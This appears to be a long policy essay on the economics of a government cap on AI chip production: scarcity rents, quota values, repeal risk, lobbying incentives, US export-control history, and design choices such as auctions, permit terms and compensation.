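A pause can also leave chip production unrestricted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China during which both countries keep adding computing power. Each year, a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, so the other would need to monitor it more closely. The growing risk could lead governments to add a chip cap later. Buyers who expected a cap would pay more for chips beforehand, and part of the transitional gain would go to the sellers.

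### What a chip and a quota would be worth

Suppose a cap adds $10,000 a year to what a chip earns, and the chip lasts five years. If investors want a return of 10%, the extra income adds about $37,900 to the price of a new chip. This scarcity value falls to about $17,400 when the chip has two years left, and to zero after five years.

Suppose a company has the permanent right to make one of these chips every year. It can charge $37,900 above the ordinary price for each chip, so the right is worth ten times that, or about $379,000. Repeal costs the owner of the right that full amount no matter when it happens, compared with at most $37,900 for the owner of a new chip and at most $17,400 for the owner of a three-year-old chip.

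If the cap allows a million chips a year, five million will be in use at any time, and together they will earn $50 billion a year in scarcity rent. If investors expect that rent to last forever, it is worth $500 billion. About $121 billion of this is in the installed chips. The other $379 billion, about three-quarters, is in the production quotas and so belongs to the few companies that hold them, or to their shareholders.

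The extra $10,000 a year is based on a tight cap. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. To return 10% a year over five years, a chip at that price has to earn about $8,200 a year after electricity and other running costs. In the example, the cap more than doubles those yearly earnings and raises the chip's price to about $69,000.

The $31,000 is already far above the cost of making the chip. Nvidia has few competitors, its software is hard to replace, and suppliers have often struggled to make enough memory. Repealing a cap would not change these conditions, so a government should measure scarcity value by comparing the price under the cap with an estimate of the price without one, rather than by counting Nvidia's whole profit margin. That estimate would become harder to make every year, because nobody would know how many chips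 the industry would have produced without the cap.

The table shows how the values change with other assumptions. Each row changes one thing about the example.

| Assumption | New chip | Chip with two years left | Right to make one chip a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $37,900 | $17,400 | $379,000 |
| Chips last three years | $24,900 | $17,400 | $249,000 |
| Chips last eight years | $53,300 | $17,400 | $533,000 |
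| 10% yearly repeal risk | $29,900 | $15,300 | $150,000 |
| Cap certain to end after ten years | $37,900 | $17,400 | $186,000 |
| Production stops and rent grows 20% a year | $54,500 | $32,800 | Nobody has one |

Nobody is sure how long an AI chip stays useful. In 2025 Amazon cut its accounting estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that new products replace AI chips every two or three years and that technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming a longer life.

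Chips would probably stay in use longer under a cap. Owners usually retire a chip well before it breaks, because a newer one does the same work with less electricity. If manufacturers made fewer new chips, or if the cap slowed improvements in their design, old chips would stay competitive for longer. An eight-year life raises the value of a new chip's rent by about 40%. It also means that more owners would lose years of future rent if the cap were repealed.

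Repeal risk lowers the value of the quota much more than the value of the chip, as with the taxi licence and the five-year machine. A fixed end date has the same effect. If everyone believes that the cap will end after ten years, the right to make one chip a year is worth about $186,000 at the start. But investors may doubt that it will end on time. European governments introduced milk quotas for five years and kept them for 31. If investors expected the cap to be renewed repeatedly, they would pay closer to $379,000.

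When production stops completely, the rent on each installed chip is likely to grow, because chips that fail aren't replaced and more people want to use AI. If the rent starts at $10,000 and rises by 20% a year, a five-year chip still has a scarcity value of about $32,800 after three years, nearly twice as much as in the original example.

If the halt also made chips last ten years, a new chip would have a scarcity value of about $139,000, which would rise to about $145,000 over the next three years, much as taxi medallions gained value in the 1990s. Its owner could use it for three years and then sell it at a profit, and the buyer would have a great deal to lose from repeal. A complete halt therefore makes installed chips much more like permits, even though it creates no production quotas.

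A halt to new training-capable chips would add less scarcity value to existing ones if inference-only chips were plentiful. Customers would not pay more to run a model on an old chip than on a new inference-only one, so the rent on old chips would stop growing once enough of the new ones were available.

### How quickly repeal would bring new chips

In the examples, scarcity rent disappears on the day of repeal. In practice, existing chips would keep earning it until manufacturers had time to make more.

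Suppose supply takes two years to recover after repeal, and the rent stays at $10,000 a year until then. The owner of a chip with two years left loses nothing. The owner of a new chip loses only the last three years of rent, worth about $20,600 today. But the holder of the production quota loses about $371,000 of the quota's $379,000 value, because buyers one year after repeal will pay a premium for only the one remaining year of scarcity, and buyers from the second year on will pay none.

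The delay in new supply after repeal would depend on what the factories did under the cap. If they made inference-only chips, they could probably switch back to training-capable ones fairly quickly, since the two kinds need much of the same equipment. Under a complete ban, they might have switched to phone processors or closed, and new factories for advanced chips typically take several years to build and equip. In that case, owners of installed chips would lose much less from repeal than the table suggests, because the scarcity might last longer than their chips.

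### Loans secured on chips

Some lenders to chip owners already stand to lose if the chips fall in value. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, arranged loans of $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024, both secured on its chips. The lenders also relied on contracts that commit customers to pay for using the chips. Such contracts protect a lender better than the chips do, as long as the customers can pay.

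A cap would let owners borrow more. Suppose a company buys one of the $69,000 chips from the example and borrows 70% of the price, about $48,200, at 10% interest. Repaying the loan in equal instalments over five years takes about $12,700 a year, which the company can easily pay while the chip earns $18,200 a year.

If repeal removes the rent after one year, the chip earns only $8,200 a year. The company still owes about $40,300 on a chip worth about $25,900, so the lender would lose about $14,400 if it seized and sold the chip. If repeal came after three years instead, the loss would be about $7,900. Lenders would have more reason to oppose repeal if much of the industry had bought its chips recently.

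New York's taxi lenders suffered larger losses partly because many borrowers never repaid any principal. Lenders can't safely make interest-only loans on a machine that will be worthless in five years. But they might make them after a complete halt to production, if chips were holding or gaining value. A bank that refused to make these loans would lose business to one that offered them, as long as the price of old chips kept rising.

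A production quota would be even easier to borrow against, because it doesn't wear out. A manufacturer that could sell a million chips a year at a $37,900 premium would have an extra $37.9 billion a year to pay interest. If it borrowed against that income to build factories or buy other companies, it would still owe the debt after repeal ended the premium. Its bondholders, like its shareholders, would then benefit from keeping the cap.

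Long contracts also affect who gains and who loses. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years. If one fixes the price and a cap then makes chips scarcer, the developer, not the chip's owner, keeps the extra $10,000 a year for each chip until the contract ends.

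A developer that rents a chip after the cap begins can lose money if the cap is repealed. If it agrees to pay the higher price for five years and repeal comes after three, it still owes an extra $10,000 for each of the next two years, or about $17,400 in present value. The developer holds no permit and owns no chips, but it loses exactly as much as the owner of a three-year-old chip. The owner who rented the chip to it loses nothing unless the developer fails to pay.

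## Whether a chip cap could outlast its safety rationale

Manufacturers with quotas, lenders, and developers tied to expensive contracts would all lose money if a government lifted a chip cap. They could defend the cap without mentioning the money, by arguing that advanced AI is dangerous and the cap protects people from it. As long as that is true, the cap is worth having, and it hardly matters who profits. It becomes a problem if they can still persuade people of this after it stops being true.

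### Two ways the rationale could end

The safety rationale for a cap rests on the danger the government wanted to reduce and on evidence that the cap still reduces it. The rationale ends if the danger goes away or the cap stops reducing it.

The danger would go away if researchers found ways to keep very capable models safe and showed that those methods worked, but a convincing demonstration will be hard to produce. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, points out that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before developers train it, and that existing tests often miss important capabilities. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare restrictions early instead of waiting for a clear warning. The same uncertainty would make it hard to know when to remove the restrictions, because a model could pass the tests and still be dangerous.

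A chip cap would keep chips expensive but no longer make anyone safer if developers could train dangerous models on the few chips they could still get. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, and Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of 60 a year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, a threefold reduction each year would lower that to about 410 chips in five years and two in ten.

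A cap might slow this progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments. An earlier study, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), tried to find out by how much. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) used in two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated from the original paper how many chips the researchers used and how many operations they ran. He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap.

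Even a limit of eight H100s, or a limit on total operations equal to what it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. If a cap that strict halved the pace of progress, so that training requirements fell by a factor of three every two years, the dangerous model would still need only 410 chips after ten years.

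The study could overestimate or underestimate how much computing power research needs. It counts only published experiments and leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements were higher. But researchers who are short of chips would learn to use fewer. The study also excludes methods that companies such as OpenAI kept secret, and everything after pretraining. The computing power behind a typical improvement has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median project in 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s. A cap could then be set much higher than in the past and still slow progress.

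The caps in the study also limit what each group of researchers may use. A production cap instead limits use by raising the price, so a rich developer could still buy all the chips it wanted while a university could not. Barnett concludes that governments would need to combine caps with other measures, such as legal limits on research.

A cap on training can also come too late. According to *The Closing Window*, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the weights of a dangerous model have leaked, limiting the supply of training-capable chips does not stop people from running copies, and no one can prove that every copy has been deleted.

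In both cases, the danger is greater than when the cap began. A quota holder could therefore reply that a cap that no longer works should be made stricter, and some independent researchers would agree. A government would have to ask whether a stricter cap could be enforced. Barnett thinks there is a point beyond which no cap could be enforced, for example if one ordinary graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

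### Telling safety from self-interest

People who profit from a cap may be right about the danger, so their profits alone prove nothing. Their response to an alternative policy would be more revealing. Suppose the government kept chip production at the same level but auctioned the quotas every year. The public would be just as safe, and the scarcity rent would go to the treasury. Someone who cares only about safety would have little reason to object. A manufacturer might reasonably object that it is hard to plan a factory without knowing next year's output, but longer leases at a market price would solve that problem.

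Replacing the cap with inspections is a less reliable test, because people can honestly disagree about whether inspections would work.

Quota prices are also useful evidence. If investors expect the cap to end when the danger does, a safety breakthrough that impresses independent experts should sharply lower the price of a quota. In the earlier example, the right to make one chip a year was worth $379,000 if nobody expected repeal and $150,000 at a repeal risk of 10% a year. If the price barely moved after such a breakthrough, investors might expect the cap to outlive its purpose, or they might expect generous compensation when it ends.

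The timing of changes to the cap is a third kind of evidence. A government concerned with safety would tighten the cap when models became more dangerous and loosen it when safeguards improved. A government that tightened it whenever chips became cheaper would be acting like OPEC, which limits oil production to keep prices up.

The opinions of safety researchers with no financial stake also matter, but they are not fully neutral. A long-lived cap would create jobs for inspectors, regulators and staff at research institutes, and those jobs would depend on the cap.

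### Why it might last

The companies with production quotas would have the most to lose, since there would be only a few of them and they would hold about three-quarters of the scarcity value in the earlier example. They would also have a better argument than dairy farmers did. Officials could check whether warehouses were still full of surplus butter, but the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether the cap prevented one or none was going to happen. After ten years without a catastrophe, quota holders could cite that record as proof that the cap was working.

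Politicians would have a reason to agree with them. A minister who lifted the cap would get the blame for any disaster that followed, but nobody would blame him for keeping it, because the people who might have had a new medicine or a cheaper service would never know what they had missed.

Governments could also come to depend on the money. A government that took a quarter of the premium on a million chips a year would collect about $9.5 billion. The cap it preferred would depend on how it took its share. A government that taxes sales wants more sales, while one that auctions quotas wants the quotas to sell for as much as possible in total. The auctioning government might loosen a very tight cap to raise more money, but it would never loosen it so far that quotas became worthless.

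Owners of large fleets of chips would be more divided. Suppose five companies each own a million of the five million chips in the earlier example and replace 200,000 a year. Each pays about $7.6 billion a year in scarcity premiums. A company that rents its chips to others recovers this money from its customers. Repeal would cost it about $24 billion, because it could no longer collect the premium on chips it had already bought at the high price. A company that uses its chips to run its own models has no such income to lose. Its old chips would be as useful as before, and it would save $7.6 billion a year on new ones. It would still want to keep the cap if expensive chips were shutting out its rivals and letting it charge more.

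### Why it might not

The buyers who pay for a chip cap would be better organized than taxi passengers or milk drinkers. In the Canadian milk example, each consumer lost about C$60 a year, which is too little to campaign over. The $50 billion a year that a chip cap costs in the earlier example would fall first on a few very large companies that already have lobbyists. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they now do against regulation. He adds that the people who run these companies tend to be the strongest believers in the benefits of advanced AI.

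The chips also wear out, so a few years' notice of repeal would spare their owners most of the loss, though the same notice would help holders of production quotas much less.

Governments also fear losing ground to rivals if they slow their own AI development, so Barnett thinks lasting restraint would need international inspections that major powers might refuse. A government that suspected cheating would want its own chipmakers to produce more, whatever its safety advisers thought. This pressure would be strongest while AI was still dangerous, since the most dangerous systems are likely to be the most useful to an army. A chip cap could therefore end too early, which would be much worse for safety than ending too late.

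### What happened to chip export controls

Export limits are the closest thing to a chip cap that governments have tried, and for most of 2025 and 2026 the pressure was to loosen them. The diffusion rule, due to take effect on 15 May 2025, would have capped most countries at 50,000 H100-equivalents each between 2025 and 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Carnegie also noted pressure from US companies eager to open up foreign markets. Countries left out of the most favoured group, including India and Israel, had complained too.

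Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. BIS did not claim that the danger had passed, and on the same day it issued new warnings about Chinese access to American chips.

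Next, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain previously restricted AI chip sales in China in return for export licences. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue* reports critics' warning that this could undermine the security argument for the controls. The critics had a point, since the payment does not reduce any security risk the chips pose.

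In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip nearly six times as powerful as the one it could sell before, in exchange for a 25% share of the sales. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposed the deal, called it a "pay-to-play scheme". The Justice Department had just announced arrests in a case about smuggling the same chip to China.

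BIS published the detailed conditions in January 2026, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them. Exports to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, which at least kept China behind. Exports also could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans, a condition that mainly helped domestic buyers. The official in charge argued that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American industry.

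According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Nvidia also showed the draft conditions to two buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed their comments to the government. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the government accepted any of the changes. The government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

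BIS then changed direction in November 2026, issuing a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting around existing limits by renting chips in third countries. An Institute for Progress study estimated that such rentals supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

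The new rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities have investigated whether it smuggled some of them to China, which it denies. In December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had obeyed the law. The committee's Republican chairman wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

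Two bills to tighten the controls have bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the bills as a way to stop a future president from trading the limits away.

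The United States loosened its controls under pressure from companies and foreign governments, and tightened them after a scandal. Officials defended the loosening mainly as good for American industry and diplomacy, and the tightening as a way to close a loophole. Neither argument rested on a new finding about how dangerous the chips were. These events show that wealthy companies can get chip limits relaxed quickly, even when many legislators object, and that such a victory can also be reversed quickly. Investors should therefore expect a high risk of repeal for any limit that depends on one president.

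### Why export limits are an imperfect guide

Export limits reduce a chipmaker's sales in some countries and give it nothing in return, so Nvidia lobbied against them. A production quota would let Nvidia charge a premium on every chip, so it might support one. Chipmakers would therefore probably push less hard to end a cap than their lobbying against export limits suggests.

American chip buyers, who gain from export limits, would be among the opponents of an output cap. Mint notes that chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies can no longer rent could go to American customers. An output cap would raise prices for these customers, who would be better organised than the foreign buyers that export limits exclude.

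Export limits also redirect chips to other buyers without necessarily reducing production. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026. Its sales of H200s there, together with sales of related chips, had come to $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia did not expect the new rules to reduce its total revenue because other customers were already waiting. A company that can sell everything it makes has much less reason to fight a limit on exports than a limit on production.

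The diffusion rule also ended before it took effect. Nobody had paid for a place under it, so there were no late buyers who would protest its repeal. A chip cap that had lasted ten years would be much harder to drop.

### The freeze on machine guns

The closest case of a cap adopted for safety is the American freeze on civilian machine guns. Since 1934, civilians have had to register machine guns with the federal government and pay a $200 tax whenever one changes hands. In April 1986, the House of Representatives added a ban on new civilian machine guns to a bill that otherwise relaxed gun laws. Manufacturers registered as many as they could before President Reagan signed the bill on 19 May. After that, civilians could still buy and sell guns that were already registered, but nobody could register another for civilian sale.

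This left about 176,000 machine guns that civilians can trade. A Colt M16 rifle cost roughly $1,000 before the freeze and now sells for $30,000 or more. The civilian version, which fires one shot per trigger pull, still costs about $1,000, so nearly all of the M16's price is scarcity value. Someone who bought one in 1986 has earned about 9% a year before inflation, which is a good return but probably less than shares would have earned.

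The formula for permit prices applies here too, with enjoyment in place of rent. Suppose a buyer pays $30,000 for an M16 that gives him $1,000 worth of enjoyment a year, expects its price to rise by 5% a year, and could earn 5% elsewhere. The purchase makes sense only if he thinks the risk of repeal is about 3% a year or less. If he thought the risk was 20%, he would be foolish to pay close to that price.

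By Tullock's reasoning, these owners should want the freeze to continue, but the groups that speak for gun owners publicly want it to end. Gun Owners of America, a lobbying group, has called for repeal. The National Rifle Association asked Reagan to sign the 1986 bill despite the freeze, because it valued the rest of the bill more. People who wanted to make or buy new machine guns have challenged the freeze in court, and federal appeals courts rejected two such cases, in 1990 and 2016.

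The position of these groups is weak evidence of what machine-gun owners want, because very few of America's tens of millions of gun owners have a machine gun. Some collectors say they would gladly take the loss in return for new guns at ordinary prices. This is believable for a collector who likes shooting, since he would lose $29,000 but could then buy as many as he liked. A dealer with 50 in stock would be less willing, because he would lose far more. Collectors can also say this without risk while repeal looks unlikely.

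Congress has since relaxed the 1934 law where enough gun owners cared. In 2025, it abolished the $200 tax on silencers and short-barrelled rifles, starting in 2026, but kept it on machine guns.

Whether the freeze has outlived its rationale is disputed. The federal agency that keeps the register told Congress in the 1980s that registered machine guns were seldom used in crime, and this has remained true. Opponents of the freeze conclude that registration alone was enough. But many more people would buy an M16 at $1,000 than at $30,000, and they might not be like the collectors who registered their guns before 1986. The man who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017 had bought his rifles legally and fitted them with bump stocks, devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun.

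Bump stocks also show how people get around a cap. The government banned them after the Las Vegas shooting, and the Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2024. Criminals also use small illegal parts that turn a pistol into a machine gun. Federal agents recovered more than 5,000 of these parts between 2017 and 2021, over six times as many as in the previous five years. As with better algorithms under a chip cap, the danger moved to something the limit on new guns did little to control. The freeze stayed in place, and registered guns remained expensive.

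The machine gun freeze has lasted 40 years without depending on gun owners' support. Many voters are afraid of machine guns, and few would campaign for the right to buy one. No army or industry suffers because civilians can't buy new ones, and the United States doesn't fall behind a rival because of the freeze. A chip cap might benefit from similar public fear, but its opponents would include some of the richest companies in the world, and possibly the government that imposed it.

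## Writing a chip cap that can be ended

Congress froze the supply of machine guns in 1986 without setting an end date or deciding who should keep the gain as the guns rose in value. A government that caps AI chips can settle both questions in the original law, before anyone has paid for a permit and stands to lose money.

### Who holds the permits

Some limits on AI companies need no permits. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a rule that would make AI companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Any company could still buy as many chips as it liked, so nobody would own a scarce right or lose one when the rule ended. But the government would need auditors with wide access to each company, and chips would pile up while the rule was in force. The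 group warns that if an international agreement left a lot of computing power out of AI development, progress could be very fast once the agreement collapsed.

A cap on production prevents the pile-up, but somebody then has to hold the right to make or buy each chip. Singapore limits the number of cars by requiring anyone who wants a new one to win a certificate first, and carmakers need no permit. A government could likewise require certificates from chip buyers and make each certificate last as long as the chip, so that nobody owned a permanent right to manufacture.

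This works for cars because many carmakers compete. Nvidia has few rivals, so it could raise its prices until the certificates were worth almost nothing and keep the premium itself. Where one seller dominates, the government has a better chance of collecting the premium if it issues the permits to manufacturers and charges for them.

A government that hands out permits based on past output should use a year that has already ended. If permits depended on next year's output, chipmakers would make as many chips as they could, as gunmakers did before the 1986 freeze, and defeat the purpose of the cap.

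### Collecting the rent for the public

Free permits are the easiest to get through a legislature, because they give the industry a reason to support the cap. The United States issued free permits in 1988, when it began to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave them to companies that had made or imported the chemicals in 1986, and it expected the resulting shortage to bring those companies billions of dollars in extra profit.

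Congress responded with a tax. From January 1990, companies paid $1.37 a pound on the most common of these chemicals, which was more than the chemicals had cost. The rate reached $5.35 in 1995. Congress also taxed imported goods that contained the chemicals, as well as the stocks that companies already held, so that they could not avoid paying by buying early. The tax raised nearly $3 billion in its first five years.

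While a cap binds, the price depends on what customers will pay for the limited supply, so manufacturers cannot pass the tax on and it comes out of their premium. If the tax is larger than the premium, they produce less than the cap allows and the permits become worthless. That seems to have happened, since American production in the early 1990s was well below the legal limit. The tax also made smuggling profitable, and Miami became a centre of the trade.

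A government could collect the rent on AI chips with a yearly charge on each chip in use. In the earlier example, the cap added $10,000 a year to what a chip earned. A charge of $8,000 would leave the owner $2,000 of that. The scarcity value of a new chip would then fall from $37,900 to about $7,600, and the value of the permanent right to make one chip a year would fall from $379,000 to about $76,000. The charge would also recover most of the transitional gain on chips bought before the cap. But officials would have to estimate the rent, and if they set the charge above $10,000, customers would stop replacing worn-out chips.

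An auction spares officials from guessing what a quota is worth, but it needs competing bidders. If Nvidia can earn more from a quota than any rival can, it has to pay only slightly more than the next-highest bid.

Either method gives the treasury a financial interest in keeping the cap. The government could weaken that interest by dividing the money equally among residents. If the United States collected all of the $37.9 billion a year that manufacturers would otherwise earn in premiums, each resident would receive about $110, which is too little for anyone to campaign to keep the cap.

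### How long a permit lasts

Singapore has limited the number of vehicles since May 1990. The government auctions certificates twice a month, and each certificate lets the holder register one vehicle and use it for ten years. Every winner in a category pays the same price, which is one dollar more than the highest losing bid. After ten years the owner must take the vehicle off the road or renew the certificate at the average price of the previous three months. Renewing for five years costs half as much, but the owner can do it only once.

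The price of a certificate for a small car fell to S$2 in late 2008 and reached S$106,000 in October 2023, when one for a larger car cost just over S$150,000. In 2018 the government stopped letting the number of cars grow, so the supply of new certificates now depends mainly on how many old cars leave the road.

At a 5% return, a price of S$106,000 for a ten-year certificate implies a scarcity rent of about S$13,700 a year. A permanent certificate with that rent would cost about S$275,000. If Singapore lifted the limit without compensation, an owner with five years left would lose about S$59,000, a little over a fifth of the cost of a permanent certificate.

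The renewal rule matters as much as the ten-year term. A holder who renews pays roughly what a newcomer pays, so he could lose only the value of the years he has already bought. The system leads owners to scrap or export cars that still run well, and people with less money cannot afford to compete for certificates. The government also collects several billion Singapore dollars a year from the system, and the limit is still in place after 36 years.

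Chile gave away time-limited fishing rights, and the holders kept them. In the 1990s, the country's industrial fishing companies raced to catch as much as possible before the fleet reached its total limit. A 2001 law ended the race by giving shipowners shares of the catch, largely based on what they had caught before. The companies could then plan their fishing and retire boats they no longer needed.

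Chile's fishing quota law was to last two years. Before it ran out, Congress extended the quotas for ten more. In 2013 a new law replaced them with 20-year renewable licences that holders could sell or lease, and let the government auction at most 15% of the industrial catch. A court later convicted Corpesca, one of the largest fishing companies, of bribing legislators.

Chile had good reason to keep limiting the catch, since the fish still needed protection, but much less reason to keep giving the same companies a free share. Yet each time the rights were due to expire, the holders were the ones with boats, factories and employees, and no other companies were used to bidding. A chip law that gave away every quota for the first three years and promised auctions afterwards would run the same risk. Auctioning a tenth of the quotas from the first year would create rival bidders, and voters could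 see from the auction price how much the government was giving away with the rest.

### Selling permits and borrowing against them

Banning permit sales does not fully prevent late buyers, because a buyer can take over the whole company that holds the permit. The ban also stops an efficient manufacturer from expanding by buying quota from a less efficient one. A short term makes the ban largely unnecessary, because the buyer of a three-year quota never pays for more than three years of rent. The government can then allow sales, which also reveal the quota's price.

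Loans need more care, as New York's taxi lenders discovered. Singapore limits most car loans to 60% or 70% of the purchase price, including the certificate. It also limits them to seven years, so borrowers finish paying before a new ten-year certificate expires.

A government can also become a lender by accident. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission auctioned radio licences to small American companies and let them pay in instalments. NextWave bid about $4.7 billion, paid roughly a tenth of it, and went bankrupt. The commission cancelled the licences and auctioned them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law did not allow the cancellation. A chip law could avoid this problem by requiring manufacturers to pay before they produce anything.

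### Expiry or continuation

Legislators also have to decide what happens to the cap if they later do nothing. If the cap expires unless renewed, those who benefit from it need a new law to keep it, and opponents only have to delay that law until the cap expires. Europe's milk quotas ended this way.

The same rule can end a cap that people still need. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic rifles for ten years. President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, but Congress didn't pass one, and the ban lapsed in 2004. Researchers disagreed about whether the ban had saved lives, and Congress never settled the question. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension. It expired in February 2026, when each country still had well over a thousand warheads deployed.

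If a cap continues until somebody ends it, delay helps the people who hold the capped goods. Canada's milk quotas and the machine gun freeze have both lasted for decades this way, and an unneeded chip cap could last just as long.

Whether a government should risk lifting the cap too early or keeping it too long depends on how much each mistake would cost. Suppose lifting the cap would double the number of chips in use. By the triangle method used for New York's taxis, the cap costs the economy half of its $50 billion yearly rent, or $25 billion a year. Suppose also that lifting it while AI is still dangerous adds a 1% chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster, an average loss of $100 billion a year. The government should then keep the cap until it is at least 75% sure the danger has passed, when the expected loss from lifting it falls to $25 billion a year. If the yearly chance of disaster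 is only 0.1%, the expected loss is at most $10 billion a year, so the cap costs more than it saves even while AI is still dangerous. Nobody can measure these chances well, but anyone who thinks a catastrophe is a serious possibility should prefer a cap that continues by default.

A cap can stay in force indefinitely even if its permits expire. Singapore's limit on vehicles has no end date, but each vehicle certificate expires. A chip cap could likewise stay in force until the legislature lifted it, while each quota ended after three years. If legislators did nothing, the cap would still protect the public, and no manufacturer would keep its quota.

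To stop the cap from continuing out of habit, the law could require a vote every few years, after a report by reviewers with no financial stake in chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, similarly required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

### What the chip proposals say about ending

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could amend the agreement only by consensus. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The consensus rule would also let one government block a change because its own chipmakers profited from the limits.

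The Council would hold a review conference every three years. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include strong controls on misuse and a record, over years, of reliably solving problems in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). How governments would verify that these conditions had been met is an open question.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or disable them permanently. The article on withdrawal does not mention compensation. If a production limit had raised the price of a chip to $69,000, its owner could lose the full $69,000, not just the $37,900 of scarcity value. Chip owners would therefore lobby hard against leaving, which would help preserve the agreement.

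The Council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. But the article that gives it this power doesn't specify how manufacturers would share the total, or whether they could sell their quotas.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' section on production limits also does not cover whether quotas would be free, how long they would last or what would happen to them at the end.

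They do propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit on training, for example when a new model matches the performance of earlier ones with less computing power. This gives the panel a reason to tighten the limit, but no comparable test for loosening it. A drafter should leave out their provision for adjusting production quotas to demand, because manufacturers would point to weak demand whenever they wanted smaller quotas and higher prices.

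Holliday described the hardwired pause to Nautilus as "temporary but durable". Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, write that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. That estimate covers how long a pause could work, but a government would still need a way to decide when it was no longer needed. The plan to phase out older training-capable chips would make ending the pause safer, because developers would have few chips left to restart the race with.

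*Agreements Have a Clock* describes Plan A, another proposal from the AI Futures Project, as a pause with fixed dates, in which the United States and China would stop in 2035 and restart in 2040. A fixed term reduces the value of any right created under the pause, provided investors believe the pause will end on schedule. But the paper warns that the time each country has to respond to a secret advance by the other could run out before the pause ends.

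For the United States alone, the AI Futures Project treats a complete pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce rules that let training resume. Eventually, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company created, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. This would tie the limit closely to the danger. But the group expects companies to press the assessors to find their systems safe, and worries that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

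### What holders are owed

A law can set compensation before anyone has a claim. In Singapore, an owner who gives up his car early gets back part of what he paid for the certificate, in proportion to the time left. If he paid S$106,000 and gives it up after five years, he gets S$53,000, which is close to the S$59,000 that the remaining years are worth. A chip law could offer the same refund if the government ended the cap. A company that received its quota free would get nothing back.

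Kaplow's objection to compensation is weaker here. A promise of refunds would still make quotas more expensive, but in an auction the extra money would go to the government, which would also have to pay the refunds. Companies would gain little by lobbying for the cap.

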